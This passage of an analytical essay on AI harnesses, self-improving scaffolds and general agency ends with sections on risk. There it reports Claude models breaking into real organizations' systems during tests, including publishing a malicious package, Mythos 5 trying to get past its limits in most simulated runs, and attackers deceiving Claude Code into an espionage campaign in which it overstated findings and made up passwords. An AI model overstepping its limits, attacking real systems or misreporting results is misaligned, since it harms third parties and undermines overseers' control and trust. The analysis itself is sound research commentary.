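The agent from the SWE-bench search transferred well, scoring within two points on Polyglot of the agent developed there. The Polyglot agent transferred poorly, gaining little more than a point with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues cite both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but only the first supports this. Transfer between programming languages was better. An agent developed only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one developed on all the languages.

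The 40-point gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably reflects the weakness of the first agent as much as the quality of the search. Even a capable model is seriously handicapped if it has to rewrite a whole file to change one line, and removing that requirement should help almost any model.

### A harness that changes during the game

The Darwin Gödel Machine finishes its design before anyone uses it on a new task, but Continual Harness, which Karten and colleagues built, rewrites itself while it plays. It can change its instructions, its memory, a set of saved Python routines called skills, and the helper agents it can call. Periodically, in a separate request, the model rereads the record of play and corrects all four without restarting the game.

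Continual Harness started *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald* without memories or hand-made tools. Karten reports that it got through the early and middle parts of both games about as efficiently as a hand-built harness. Joel Zhang, who built the Gemini harness for *Pokémon Blue*, also worked on the project. The result suggests that a model can write for itself much of what Zhang once had to supply, though it doesn't cover the late puzzles for which he added a special agent.

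On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Continual Harness scored more than twice as high as the Hermes agent with the same Gemini model, though Hermes completed more levels, 70 to 64. Hermes scored lower because extra actions reduce the score. On the levels it completed, Hermes took an average of 15.3 times as many actions as a person, while Continual Harness took 1.48 times as many. Hermes threw away most of its code after a single use, while Continual Harness took 62% of its actions by running saved skills. Measuring how much those skills helped would require a run without them.

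Continual Harness also cost far less than Hermes ($774 versus $5,674), partly because their stopping rules differed. Karten's team stopped Continual Harness once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, when finishing the level could earn at most 4% of its credit. Hermes could continue for 10,000 actions.

Hand-built harnesses have reached 99% or more on these games, but with newer models, so the gap doesn't measure the value of human design. People, not the model, came up with some sensible, general changes to Continual Harness before it played the games. They adjusted when it rebuilt its prompt, made it review its play after every completed level or lost game, and added a confidence rating from 1 to 5 to each memory.

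### Twenty-seven attempts at self-improvement

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) ran a much more controlled test. They gave a model a coding tool, instructions for connecting to ARC-AGI-3, and a short prompt that asked for a high score at a reasonable cost. The prompt contained no strategy or advice on memory or planning. The model wrote a complete harness and then played five practice games through it. It read the code, scores and logs, revised the harness, played the same games again and revised it once more. Nobody edited the code or gave hints between stages.

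Lehmann and Vahdati tested all three versions on 20 other public games whose results the model never saw. They repeated the procedure three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, which gave 27 independent series of harnesses. The experiment cost at least $18,129, of which about $1,350 was spent on writing and revising the code and most of the rest on playing the games.

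Claude Sonnet 5's first harnesses scored close to zero on the 20 games, while the best of GPT-6 Astra's scored 97. Sonnet's harnesses still scored near zero when GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, used them to play, so the problem was Sonnet's designs and not just its play.

The revisions were less impressive, raising the average score by 8.4 points on the practice games but by only 2.8 on the other 20, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. Of the 27 final harnesses, 15 did better than the first version and 12 did worse. In one series, Sol fixed how its harness used memory and limited decisions, and the score rose from 29 to 54. In another, it cut the cost from $31 to $7 per game, and the score fell from 44 to 22.

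Part of the trouble was that the models always changed the harness. They could have kept the old version, but all 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati worked out what would have happened if someone had used whichever version did best on the practice games.

| Version used | Average on the 20 other games | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24.5 | $10.30 |
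| Second revision | 27.3 | $7.57 |
| Best of the three on the practice games | 29.1 | $9.15 |

This rule raised the gain to 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.7. They thought of it after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. A longer search might also do better, since this one had only two revisions and the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds.

The self-written harnesses scored far below the best hand-built one for the same model. With Claude Opus 5 at the higher of the study's two effort settings, the Tycho harness scored 100 on every public game. The final harnesses that Opus wrote for itself at that setting averaged 40 on 20 of those games. Tycho's developers, including Lehmann and Vahdati, had used all the public games to choose among versions, so its 100 isn't a score on unseen games. Tycho also called the model hundreds of times per game, while Opus's harnesses called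 it 14 to 18 times, perhaps because Opus had been prompted to be economical.

### Would the same computation be better spent on more attempts?

Searching for a harness means running the model on the practice tasks repeatedly, and the model will solve some tasks on a later try even if the harness is no better. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared rewriting the harness with simply retrying the tasks. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and gave every method five rounds per task. The figures below are averages for three models.

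| Method | Final answer correct, no test results available | Solved at least once, test results available |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Rewriting one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting the harness separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

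Neither kind of rewriting beat the best form of repetition. Without test results, rewriting one harness for all tasks did slightly worse than leaving it unchanged. When the agents could see test results, a single attempt with the best rewritten harness solved 69.7% of tasks, about two percentage points more than with the original. Most of the rise to 79.0% therefore came from having five attempts.

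A better harness could still be worth developing if people could reuse it on new tasks, since repeated attempts have to be run for every new task. Wang and colleagues tested this by developing a harness on 45 tasks, using 10 others to choose a version, and trying it on the remaining 34. The average on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after development. They call this severe overfitting, but the harness had hardly improved on the tasks used to develop it either, so there was little gain to carry over.

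The result on ARC-AGI-3 was very different. Wang and colleagues started from a version of VISTA, a strong hand-built harness, that could not update its memory. They then let the agent rewrite parts of the harness during each game.

| What the agent could rewrite | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and other parts | 77.5 | 38.2 |

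Full rewriting raised both models' scores by about 80%. In the game TR87, Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. Every run was limited to 2,000 game actions, but this doesn't guarantee equal computation, because an agent can use a lot of computation writing tools without taking an action.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to improve, since a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve. The games are harder, have unfamiliar rules, and give detailed feedback during play. The agents also used each change in the game that had prompted it. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, the changes had to help in different games, which is much harder. Together, the two studies are better evidence that models can build tools for a problem they are working on than that they can design a harness for problems they haven't seen.

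### People still write the outer loop

Someone who accepts all these results can still point out that people wrote the search itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, they wrote the rules for keeping old agents and choosing which to modify. They also wrote the prompt that another model, o1, used to diagnose failures. In it, for example, they advised against forcing the agent to use particular tools and asked for improvements that would work on any software project.

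Keeping only the latest agent instead of an archive cut the SWE-bench score from 50% to 23%, while having the first agent make every change cut it only to 39%. By this measure, the human-designed archive contributed more than the agents' growing skill at modifying themselves. But neither the archive nor the prompt contained a fix for any of the software problems, so both were general search methods.

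*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can rewrite more of the loop, editing the procedure that proposes improvements as well as the agent that does the tasks. The system added lasting memory and performance tracking to itself. The improvement procedure it developed while working on paper review and robot reward design also helped it build better agents for grading olympiad mathematics. Nearly all of this benefit came from the procedure rather than from the agents that had done the earlier tasks. In the main experiments, however, people still set the evaluation and the rule for choosing which version to modify.

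Researchers can measure how much each hand-written rule contributes by replacing it or letting a model rewrite it. These experiments can't settle whether people deserve the credit just for starting the process, but Block's comparison of a learning machine to a child is a good reason to think people don't.

Choosing the score is a more serious human contribution. A score sets the system's goal without specifying how to reach it, but it also separates good changes from bad ones, which is much of the work of improving a scaffold. Some newer systems try to work with less guidance of this kind. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) describes one in which a model compares pairs of outputs, and the model that rewrites the harness has no access to the instructions for judging them. *Harness^2* (2026) describes another that improves its harness over a series of tasks without access to the correct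 answers. In fields such as biology, where experts often have to decide which findings are valuable, the loop can't run unattended unless a model can make that judgment reliably.

### The search may fit the benchmark

A system that keeps whatever changes raise its score may collect tricks that work only on its practice tasks. This was an obvious risk for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its diagnosis prompt included SWE-bench's private tests. Zhang and colleagues found no stored solutions in the logs or code, but the agent's success on Polyglot is stronger evidence that it hadn't just memorized answers.

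Testing on held-out tasks can settle this objection for any particular system, and results so far show that overfitting is common but avoidable. Lehmann and Vahdati found that practice scores overstated improvement by 5.6 points on average. They also cite an experiment in which a system completed 39 of 40 planned updates while its success on test tasks fell by 14.5 points. Another group got improvements that carried over to new tasks after 20 to 40 rounds by limiting the size of each edit and rejecting gains that might be due to chance.

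A harness that rewrites itself during play needs a slightly different test. Nobody expects the tools it wrote for one game to work in the next, so the tester should return it to its starting state and let it play new games. Karten's team and Wang's team both used the public games. Running the same systems on the held-back games would show whether the rewriting process had been tuned to games that people already knew.

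### The model may be remembering human designs

Language models are trained on many papers and programs about scaffolds. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best ideas, such as editing by line and having a model pick the best of several attempts, were all familiar to people who build coding agents. The system may have worked them out from its failures, or recalled them from training once the logs made them relevant.

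One harness-writing method includes an "explore agent" that searches for harnesses people have already tuned for the benchmark. Wang and colleagues switched this agent off to measure what the system learned from feedback, but they couldn't remove similar designs from the models' memories.

Recall is especially likely to explain the first harnesses in Lehmann and Vahdati's study, because the models wrote them before they had any full games to learn from. How much this matters depends on what the models recalled. A model that recalls that keeping notes is useful is applying general knowledge, as an engineer does, and nobody supplied that knowledge for the task. But if the model recalls a published harness for ARC-AGI-3, it is getting the kind of help the original objection was about, even though it wrote the code itself.

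An experiment could only partly separate these cases. The cleanest test would be to train a strong model on data with no scaffold designs, but that would be extremely expensive. A cheaper test would change the games so that the well-known designs stop working. For example, many successful ARC-AGI-3 harnesses check a model of the rules against every past move. If moves sometimes failed at random, that check would reject even a correct set of rules. A model that was only copying the design would probably keep searching for rules that fit perfectly, while one that understood why the design worked could read the logs and start estimating probabilities.

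## What does each kind of system show about general agency?

A model that notices its method has stopped working and looks for a better one has at least some *general agency*, the ability to pursue goals in unfamiliar settings. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (eggsyntax, 2024) defined the related idea of general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in new situations. Agency also requires acting on conclusions and deciding how to divide up the work.

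Suppose a bakery owner asks an AI to find out why sales have fallen and fix the problem. Nobody tells the AI whether to start with the prices, the staff or the street outside, so it has to choose what to look into, in what order, and when to give up on an idea. General agency comes in degrees, since people also make such choices much better in some settings than in others.

### The bakery under four conditions

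| What the AI works with | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | The model can do the task unaided, unless it remembers the answer from training | We learn little, because it may only have lacked memory or a way to act |
| General-purpose harness | The model can work out its own approach, if the task is unfamiliar | The model probably can't do the task yet, if the harness worked properly |
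| Bespoke pipeline, known tasks | The model can do the steps its designers left to it | The model can't do even those steps, or the designers chose bad ones |
| Bespoke pipeline, held-out tasks | The designers' method covers more than the tasks they saw | The method doesn't fit the new tasks, though the model might solve them without it |

A bare model can read the owner's description and suggest causes, but it can't open the accounts or wait a week to see whether a price cut worked. So its answer is evidence about its reasoning but hardly tests its agency.

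In a general-purpose harness, the same model can read the accounts, send emails and keep notes. If it finds that roadworks have closed the nearest bus stop and arranges deliveries until the stop reopens, that is good evidence of general agency. The evidence is much stronger if the same harness and model also do well at unrelated jobs, since a single success might come from a similar case in the training data.

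The designers of a bespoke pipeline might know that prices explain most falls in sales, so they build it to compare a bakery's prices with those of nearby shops. When price is the cause, the model only has to read two lists. The pipeline may work equally well for a bakery its designers don't know, but they still deserve the credit for knowing where to look. When roadworks are the cause, the pipeline fails without showing whether the model would have found that cause itself.

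In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Gary Marcus describes a pipeline that researchers at Tufts University built for a robot to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack from one place to another, one piece at a time. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has long criticized the idea that larger language models are enough. The pipeline combined a neural network, which recognized patterns, with a symbolic planner, a conventional program that worked out the moves. With three blocks, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, which it had never seen, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural systems always failed.

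This is good evidence that the method extends to taller towers, but not that the system could solve a different puzzle or run a bakery. Marcus acknowledges that the system is "purpose-built."

### If building the scaffold is the hard part

In the discussion of eggsyntax's post, one participant argued that much of the intelligence people get paid for goes into building the scaffold. A good employee does this without thinking of it as a separate task, by breaking a vague job into parts and changing the plan when something goes wrong. If engineers have to do that for a model, the model lacks a large part of what makes the employee valuable, even if it does the rest well.

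The participant compared scaffolded models to the Egyptian army in the 1973 war with Israel. The army drilled its troops and scripted their movements in detail, which let it fight as if it had a competent officer corps. Once the script ended, officers had to make complicated decisions on the spot, and the army lost its cohesion. Its earlier gains were real but depended on events following the plan.

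Current engineering practice gives this argument some support. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes harness engineering as finding each mistake an agent makes and building something to prevent it from happening again. The engineer notices the mistake, works out its cause and thinks of a rule that covers similar cases. If a bakery's manager needed a colleague to write a new rule after every mistake, we would probably say the colleague was running the bakery.

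Early general-purpose agents also did badly when they had to make their own plans. Another participant in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* noted that breaking a task into parts seems closely related to planning and reasoning, and suspected that this was why AutoGPT, one of the first such agents, was disappointing.

The argument works well against bespoke pipelines but less well against general-purpose harnesses. eggsyntax agreed that success with a task-specific scaffold would be poor evidence of general reasoning. A third participant asked what would follow if a scaffolded model did well on tasks picked at random from all human mental work, and pointed out that some software, such as a text editor, is useful for a very wide range of jobs. If engineers finish a harness before anyone picks the tasks, they can't have written a script for each one, so the model itself must be dividing up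 much of the work.

The argument also assumes that a model needs the scaffold it has. Testing this requires removing the scaffold or letting the model build its own, and the answer can change quickly. GPT-6 Astra could already write a good harness for ARC-AGI-3. Eighteen months later, eggsyntax wrote that within four months almost all the specific evidence behind the post's doubts no longer applied to leading models.

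### Revealing an ability or supplying it

*Elicitation* means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's abilities. Defenders of scaffolded results often say that a scaffold only elicits an ability the model already has, so the model's score without the scaffold is a lower bound on that ability.

A little arithmetic makes this plausible. If a task takes 15 steps and a model has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, it will get all 15 right only 46% of the time, even though it knows how to do every step. Now suppose a harness that contains no plan checks each step and lets the model retry once. If the checks are always right and a retry is as likely to work as a first try, the chance of failing at a step falls to 0.25%, and the model completes the whole task 96% of the time. Two AI researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, have argued that errors of this kind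 could explain why models fail at long tasks, and eggsyntax mentions this as a reason to expect better models to overcome the problem.

A harness can also hide a model's ability by doing something other than what the model intends. The University of Washington's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* calls this mismatch the "intent-execution gap." If a model chooses the right edit to a program and the harness makes a different one, repairing the harness adds nothing to the model's understanding of programming.

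An experiment at Anthropic is harder to classify. An engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games from a one-sentence description. When a single agent did all the work, the characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. The engineer then tried a harness with three agents, all running the same model. A planner expanded the description into 16 features, a generator built them in stages, and an evaluator clicked through the result and reported bugs. This version cost more than 20 times as much, but its games ran, although one level had a wall too high to jump.

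Claude wrote the plan, the code and the bug reports, so it could clearly do all three. But the engineer decided that there should be a plan and that a separate agent should check the work. When the engineer later removed the planner from a version using the newer Opus 4.6, the model started building without first writing a specification, and its programs had fewer features. The model didn't plan enough without being told to, although it was able to. If knowing when to plan is part of agency, one can reasonably say that the engineer supplied that part.

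The evaluator also got some of its judgment from the engineer. At first it would find a real problem, dismiss it as minor and approve the work. Several times, the engineer checked its logs for decisions that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt.

A bare model's score on a task is a lower bound on how well the model can do that task with help. It isn't a lower bound on general agency, since a bare model can get a high score by remembering the answers. An improvement from a scaffold is evidence of a hidden ability in the model only if the scaffold didn't supply that ability. The replay program for ARC-AGI-3, for example, provides no evidence about the model inside it.

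### Human knowledge in the training

Removing the scaffold doesn't remove the human contribution, because training also carries human knowledge of a task, as it did in NVIDIA's contest models. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) explains how training can even take over part of a scaffold's job. When companies train a model to reason at length, a program called a verifier checks its answers, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the correct ones more likely. A scaffold can use the same verifier after training to reject wrong answers before anyone sees them. The paper therefore describes this kind of training as partly "compiling" the verifier's signal into the model. If a company then deletes the verifier from its scaffold, the system looks simpler but may depend on people just as much as before, because people still chose the problems and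 wrote the verifier.

People also teach models directly. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that he didn't believe companies could reach superintelligence by methods that include hiring "thousands of people to school your system in post-training" (Shwartz-Ziv and Roush, 2025).

This is a good reply to anyone who treats the bare model as a system without human help, but it doesn't make a bespoke pipeline better evidence of general agency. Building a bespoke pipeline is more like giving a student the exam questions in advance, while training the bare model is more like private tutoring.

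Still, a model's training can carry over to new problems, as a tutor's lessons can. Kambhampati and colleagues tested this with simple problems about rearranging stacks of blocks. In a second version, called Mystery Blocksworld, they changed only the names of the objects and actions.

| Model | Ordinary names | Changed names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1, trained to reason | 97% | 42.6% |
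| o1-preview, trained to reason | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The two reasoning models could solve many problems without the familiar words, so they had learned more than a set of phrases. But their scores fell by about 45 and 54 points, which suggests that much of their skill was tied to the usual wording. The new names were also confusing, which may explain part of the drop. As eggsyntax points out, one object could "feast" another, which goes against ordinary English.

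These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but anyone could run the same kind of test on a newer model or a custom pipeline.

### What the bitter lesson predicts

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers tend to work as if the available computation will stay the same, in which case adding their own knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so general methods overtake theirs over a slightly longer period. Sutton's examples include chess, where a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game.

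If Sutton is right, most hand-built structure in today's pipelines is temporary. OpenAI's programming systems fit this prediction, since o3 won gold with a much simpler strategy than o1-ioi's. Part of Anthropic's experience fits it too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it seemed to be running out of room for the conversation, so engineers built a harness that periodically started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so the engineers dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, an engineer also stopped dividing the work into stages.

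However, the planner remained useful, and so did the evaluator when a task was close to the limit of what the model could do. As models improve, people give them harder tasks, and checking becomes useful again at the new limit. Each part of a scaffold may therefore be temporary, even if the best systems always have a scaffold.

Sutton's prediction about which methods will win in the long run doesn't determine what a present result is evidence of. Suppose a model succeeds this year only because a person supplied the main idea, and next year's model produces that idea without help. This year's success still wouldn't be evidence that this year's model could have done the same.

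The "general methods" in Sutton's argument also don't necessarily produce general agents. Massive search can be used for many problems, but the machine that beat Kasparov could only play chess.

### The case for hybrids

Some researchers think outside structure should be permanent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is so good because it is *neurosymbolic*, meaning it combines neural networks with explicit rules and programs. His evidence is leaked source code that includes a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, much of it if-then rules. When someone asked in May why he saw AI companies' use of harnesses as a failure, Marcus (2026) replied that he saw it as "absolute vindication."

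A product doesn't have to be a pure neural network to be impressive, and ordinary code does some jobs more reliably than a neural network. *Stop Tuning Prompts. Build a Harness* (Diri, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying of large software projects that the harness "determines how Claude Code performs more than the model alone."

But Marcus also says that scaling isn't what made Claude Code better, and the leaked file can't establish that. We can't infer from its length how much worse the product would be without it. Liu and Han's comparison of coding harnesses is evidence that the choice of model still matters a great deal, but it doesn't measure what ordinary code adds, since all three harnesses contained some.

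It also isn't clear what counts as a hybrid. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, leave open whether giving a model a Python interpreter is neurosymbolic in the same way as connecting it to a dedicated logic program. If it is, nearly every modern agent is a hybrid, and the success of hybrids isn't evidence for any particular design. Belle and Marcus consider hybrids probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

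*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam, Guan and others, 2024) proposes LLM-Modulo, a framework in which a language model suggests plans and external verifiers test them. If a plan fails, the verifiers can report why, and the model tries again. The user sees only plans that have passed. This is valuable because the reasoning models that Kambhampati and colleagues tested would confidently produce plans for unsolvable problems, along with elaborate justifications. A sound verifier would reject all of those plans. Putting o1 into this framework also made it more accurate, so Kambhampati's team recommends using reasoning models as better generators inside such systems.

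More recent work also supports separate checking. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which fixed code coordinates six language-model roles to gather evidence about whether an agent has done its task. Adding this system to a working agent raised the agent's success on three benchmarks. Because models do much of the checking, the system can't offer the guarantees of a sound verifier.

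Someone who needs a correct plan should probably prefer a hybrid, whoever deserves the credit. A hybrid's success is misleading only when people credit it to the model alone. Whether that success is evidence of general agency depends on who chooses and builds the symbolic parts for a new problem. A verifier for block puzzles can't check a bakery's recovery plan. Kambhampati and his coauthors expect language models to help build the knowledge that verifiers rely on, and Marcus says he would like a general-purpose system that can work out what structure each occasion needs. A hybrid that did this for the bakery, without engineers preparing it for the job, would have general agency.

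## Can a bespoke pipeline be dangerous without general agency?

A system that engineers have to prepare for each job lacks general agency, but it may still be dangerous. People may find the lack of agency reassuring because the model can do something harmful only inside a pipeline that people built for it.

Whether a bespoke pipeline can be dangerous without general agency depends on where the harm would come from. In *misuse*, people intentionally use an AI system to cause harm. In *loss of control*, an AI system pursues aims that its operators did not set. The forum post *AGI isn't just a technology* similarly distinguishes something that decides to kill you and plans how to do it from something that kills you through accident or misuse.

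A model's dependence on a bespoke pipeline is a fairly good reason to worry less about loss of control, but hardly any reason to worry less about misuse. Misuse doesn't require much agency from the AI, because the people involved can choose the target, make the plan and fix whatever breaks. A machine that opens only one kind of lock can't choose a house to rob, but a burglar would still find it very useful. Loss of control is different, because a system that acts against its operators' wishes can't rely on them to build the next part of its plan.

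Even for loss of control, we have to know that the model needs the pipeline. A low score in one poor harness isn't enough to show this, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. Developers should test the model in a good general-purpose harness to measure the risk of loss of control, and in the best pipeline that a capable group could build to measure the risk of misuse.

### Broad ability from narrow services

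Researchers have often imagined very advanced AI as a single rational agent with its own goals. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. A service does a limited job, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Drexler, who was then at the University of Oxford, set out the argument in a series of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019):

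1. AI systems come from research and development, and what they do is perform tasks.
2. In time they will be able to perform the tasks that people do, and more.
3. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI will be able to automate it.
4. Automated AI research will improve the technology that does the research.
5. This leads to services for every kind of task, including the task of developing new services.

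Generality would then belong to the whole collection of services rather than to any one agent. If the bakery owner asked such a collection for help, one service might read the accounts, another might report that no existing service can predict the effect of roadworks, and a third might build one that can. None of them would have the bakery's success as a lasting goal.

If Drexler is right, many narrow pipelines could together give a malicious person very broad abilities. Loss of control would be less likely, since each one stops when its job is done. But a system that detects a missing service and orders a new one is deciding how to divide up the work, which is part of general agency. Whether the collection has general agency therefore depends on how many of those decisions people still make.

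The main objection is that people won't leave AI in this form. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that "tool AIs," which only compute and leave every action to humans, will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents that act and learn by themselves. A bakery whose owner has to approve every email would fall behind one whose AI sends them without asking. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025) adds that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and that companies want this because their customers do.

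*Tools want to become agents* describes another route, in which someone asks a planning tool for the best plan their resources allow. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Branwen's argument doesn't fully apply to Drexler's services, which can take actions within a job without waiting for approval. Some recent developments do support the argument. The developers of Kosmos replaced its specialized research agents with a single agent, and Joel Zhang replaced his hand-written Pokémon specialists with general tools. These changes are evidence that specialized parts tend to disappear, but both systems still work on tasks that people give them, and the changes don't show that they are acquiring lasting goals of their own.

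Both views can also be right at different times. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that powerful tools would strengthen any agent that later uses them. A collection of services that posed little risk of loss of control could become much more dangerous if someone connected it to one capable agent.

### Seven pipelines for finding security flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge tested specialized pipelines in a field where misuse is a serious concern. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in real open-source software. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the systems' code and results.

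| Team | What the designers built | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Several independent flaw-finding modules and eight repair agents | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | A fixed workflow that used models only where ordinary tools fell short | 219.4 |
| Theori | Agents that worked as independently as possible | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23 separate strategies, in code written mostly by AI | 153.7 |
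| Shellphish | 53 components on a custom platform | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Conventional testing tools, with models in supporting roles | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | A program that distributed tasks among several models | 9.6 |

Together, the systems found 54 and patched 43 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later put the number of unplanted flaws at 25, 12 of which were patched.

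DARPA's figure of about $152 per task covers each successful proof of a flaw, patch, check of a bug report, or set of linked results, according to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, so it is not the cost of finding a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws in DARPA's count, though the total includes the cost of seven teams looking for the same flaws. Trail of Bits (2025) reported a cost of $181 per point for its own system, or about $40,000 for the whole run.

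Some of this work didn't need a bespoke pipeline. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and a simple agent specialized in security on the same older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each of the 63 planted flaws, they gave both agents an input that triggered it, while the contest systems had to find such inputs themselves. Claude Code patched 33 of the flaws and the specialized agent patched 31. The contest systems patched 16 that neither agent did, but missed nine that at least one of the agents patched.

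Many of the contest systems' failures had little to do with security. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stopped working partway through the final. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed. Some systems failed when a project downloaded its own copy of a testing tool, and others failed when a very large project filled their disks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliably applying basic techniques would have been enough to finish in the top three.

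A person could misuse one of these systems even though none of them had to choose a purpose, since the organizers sent them the software and defined success. To prove a flaw in this contest, a system had to supply an input that made the program behave abnormally, for instance by crashing. Breaking in usually takes more than that, but attackers also have to find flaws, and they don't have to write patches. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their study could help people build malicious tools, but argue that systems that both find and repair flaws benefit defenders more.

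### The espionage framework

In September 2025 Anthropic detected attackers using their own pipeline. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

People built the framework, chose the targets, approved each escalation and decided which data to take. The framework divided the campaign into technical tasks and tracked progress. Claude Code did most of those tasks, sorted the stolen data and kept records. The custom parts of the framework mainly connected common security tools to the model.

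Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. These figures measure labor, not credit for the campaign, since people decided the campaign's purpose and how to organize it. Anthropic's account contains no logs or code that outsiders could use to check the estimate.

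This is a clear case of a model that was dangerous even though it depended on a human-built pipeline. Claude didn't need hostile aims of its own, because the operators misled it about the purpose of the work and the framework gave it tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

Claude's unreliability slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic expects that less experienced groups could now attempt similar campaigns. That is plausible because most of the tools were already public. But this case is weak evidence for it, since the group was well funded and professionally organized.

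### Expert designers and cheap copies

A bespoke pipeline needs people who understand the task, and it often fails when the task changes. Both limits reduce the danger, but someone who gets a finished copy doesn't have to repeat the designer's discoveries. If someone repairs a fault, such as the full disks in DARPA's contest, everyone else can use the repair.

An attacker can also avoid many of a pipeline's weaknesses by choosing where to use it. The contest systems had to handle whatever software the organizers sent them, while the espionage group could try 30 organizations and benefit from the few successes. A success rate too low for a business to use may be good enough for an attacker who needs only one victim.

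All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had used these systems to find 83 vulnerabilities in software outside the contest. This is good evidence that the pipelines work beyond the original challenges, but weaker evidence that strangers can run them, because the original teams did this work, with up to $200,000 in prize money available to each. Zhang and colleagues note that the systems are hard for individuals and small teams to adopt because they were built for large cloud clusters, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge.

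Someone who copies a scaffold also needs a model to run in it. The espionage group relied on Anthropic's models, so Anthropic could ban its accounts. No company could cut off a group that ran an open model on its own computers, though that group might have to accept a weaker model.

### Real break-ins during tests

In several incidents in 2026, people had planned much less of the models' work. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

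| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognized that the company was real |
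| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an unrelated organization's system after failing to abandon its task |

These set-ups were not very specialized. In each run, a single copy of Claude used tools for 10 to 34 hours with no human turns. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the challenges as open-ended, with no prescribed method. Nobody had divided the work into steps or supplied a plan for getting into the companies the models attacked. Anthropic hasn't described the harness in detail, so it may have included tools chosen for security work. But it seems to have been much closer to a general-purpose harness than the contest pipelines or the espionage framework were.

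The task was specialized, since the instructions told the models to break into something. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products to block cyberattacks. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. However, when it simulated software and data work that the models couldn't finish within the limits set for them, Mythos 5 tried to get past those limits in 59% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did.

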